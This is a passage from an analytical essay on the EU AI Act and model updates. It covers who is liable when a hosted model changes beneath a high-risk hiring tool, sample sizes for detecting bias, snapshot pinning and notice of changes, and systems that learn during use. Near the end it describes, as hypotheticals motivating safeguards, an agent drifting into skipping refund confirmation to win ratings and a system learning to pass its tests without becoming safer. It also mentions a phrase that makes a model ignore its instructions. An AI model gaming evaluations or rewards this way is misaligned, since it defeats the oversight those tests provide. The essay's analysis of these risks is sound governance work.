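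The model provider knows when the model changed but may not know that anyone uses it for recruitment. Employers see the shortlists but have no earlier results for the same applicants. In practice, the tool's maker has to notice the change, because only the maker has both the specification and the stored test cases, and the Act makes it responsible for monitoring its product after release.

The maker may fail to detect a gap between the groups. To detect a difference between 20% and 17% with 80% power, it needs about 2,600 CVs from each group. If it replays 300 from each group every month, each month's test has only about a one-in-six chance of finding the gap. Using pairs of CVs that differ only in details revealing the applicant's group would reduce the number needed, as with the shop's paired complaints.

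Suppose the maker does notice, and the gap puts the tool in breach of the Act's requirements. If the first assessment did not plan for such a change, the tool has undergone a substantial modification, even though its maker changed nothing. Under the Act, a third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes legally responsible for it in place of the original maker. Read literally, this could make the model provider responsible for a hiring tool it does not know exists.

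That reading is hard to defend, because the model provider changed its product and the tool's maker chose an alias that could change. It makes more sense for the maker to remain responsible and carry out the new assessment. But the question is open. Schnurr lists several issues that such updates raise, including how changes to general-purpose models relate to the high-risk systems built on them.

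The tool's maker may therefore have to act on a change that only the model provider knows about. Schnurr finds that the Act largely doesn't specify who must tell whom about modifications. The closest provision is Article 25(4), which requires the maker of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the maker needs to comply. The July 2026 amendments added suppliers of an "AI model" to the text and introduced fines for breaches. The article does not mention notice of changes, but there is a strong case that it covers such notice, because a maker can't judge the effect of a change it doesn't know about.

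A model provider might try to avoid these duties by forbidding high-risk uses. Under Article 25(2), a company that clearly specifies that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one does not have to help anyone who turns it into one anyway. Article 25(4) has no such exception, and Schnurr considers it unclear whether the company still has duties as a supplier.

A medical device with an FDA-authorised plan for changes would face a similar difficulty. The manufacturer is supposed to validate each change by the plan's method before introducing it, which it can't do if the model is updated without its knowledge. Such a plan is of little use unless the manufacturer controls when the model changes.

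### Pinning a snapshot and requiring notice

A customer who pins a snapshot keeps the model she tested, though the serving stack may still change, and she can test the model's successor before switching. Pinning is nearly essential for a high-risk product, because an assessment is of little use if the product's maker can't say which model it covered.

However, a pinned model keeps its faults. Suppose the provider discovers that a phrase makes the model ignore the shop's instructions, and corrects this in the next snapshot. Customers on the alias get the correction at once, while those who pinned the old snapshot remain exposed until they test the new one and switch. The provider could protect them sooner by adding a filter in front of the old snapshot, but that would change the behaviour they tested. No policy can give a customer both complete stability and immediate safety fixes. One compromise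 is to let the provider make emergency security changes to a pinned service if it tells customers the same day.

Pinning also just postpones the retest, and the provider decides for how long. Anthropic guarantees 60 days' notice before retiring a model. If the maker of the hiring tool needs 90 days to adapt its prompts, run its tests and complete a new assessment, it would be without an assessed model for a month. It can avoid this by starting work on each successor when it comes out instead of waiting for the retirement notice. Providers could also keep old snapshots available longer for customers in regulated fields, but that takes up computing capacity newer models could use.

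Contractual notice of changes is justified because a provider can record when it changes its system, whereas customers have to infer the change from samples and will sometimes miss it. In the example above, advance notice and time to test would cut the time spent on an untested version from 76 days to none and require fewer tests.

Providers can object that they adjust their serving stacks constantly. If a provider sent weekly notices and the shop ran its full test after each one, the tests would cost about $930 a year at 3 cents a trial but $466,000 at $15 a trial. A provider that reported only important changes would have to guess which changes matter to thousands of customers, and even a small formatting change can break a customer's software. A detailed notice about a security fix could also show attackers how to exploit systems that still lack it.

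This objection is much weaker if the notice gives only the date and the layer that changed, such as the weights, the sampling or the safety filters. The provider could also put a build number in every reply, so that customers could see which build produced each test result. This would help with the live trials that Schnurr describes, in which companies randomly send some users' requests to an updated model. Without a build number, the hiring tool's maker might unknowingly mix results from two models.

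Few customers can negotiate such terms, so most will have to rely on their own specifications and tests, as Chishti and colleagues recommend. From December 2027, Article 25(4) should strengthen the position of the hiring tool's maker, but it will probably not help the shop, because a refund agent does not appear to be a high-risk system.

### Systems that learn while in use

Each version considered so far stays fixed until someone replaces it. A system could instead update its weights continuously from its conversations with users. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant that learns whenever a programmer accepts or rejects a suggestion. After six months, its weights differ from those the evaluators tested, but there was no new release to prompt another test. According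 to the article, frontier models did not yet learn this way at scale as of January 2026.

The article distinguishes this from remembering earlier chats or looking up documents, which changes the input but not the weights. The distinction matters for repairs, because the owner can delete a harmful document but has no reliable way to remove a harmful lesson from the weights. It matters less to an outside tester, because a growing memory can also change the replies, so she has to clear or record it before each trial.

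A learning system can lose a safe behaviour without anyone attacking it. Suppose the shop's agent learned from customers' satisfaction ratings. Customers who get their money at once are probably happier than those who first have to confirm the amount, so the agent would gradually learn to stop asking for confirmation. Each day's change might be too small for any test to detect.

The article proposes limits on how far a system may move from its tested state before a new test becomes compulsory, logs of what it has learned, and a separation between components that learn and components that keep it safe. It also suggests that test results should come with a period of validity. None of these ideas is fully developed, as the article acknowledges, but the last is easy to illustrate. If a test shows that the violation rate is at most u, the limit is ε and the rate rises by at most r a day, the result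 remains valid for

(ε − u) / r

days. With 998 clean trials, u is 0.3%. If the limit is 0.5% and the rate rises by at most 0.01 percentage points a day, the shop has to test again after 20 days. The weak point is r, which describes future learning. The shop can estimate it from past months, but a sudden change in what customers write could make the agent learn something harmful much faster. The formula also fails for ordinary hosted models, which tend to change in steps, because one step can use up the whole margin in a day.

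A system that is tested continuously may also learn from the tests and become better at passing them without becoming safer. A provider could avoid this by saving a copy of the weights each week, testing it with learning switched off, and releasing it if it passes. Customers would again have a fixed version for a week at a time, and would get improvements a few days late.

Such a weekly check would also suit Article 43(4). A maker can't list in advance what its system will learn, but it can state the limits the system must stay within and the tests each week's copy must pass. This works if all customers share one set of weights. If the system learned separately for each customer, each customer's model would need its own test.
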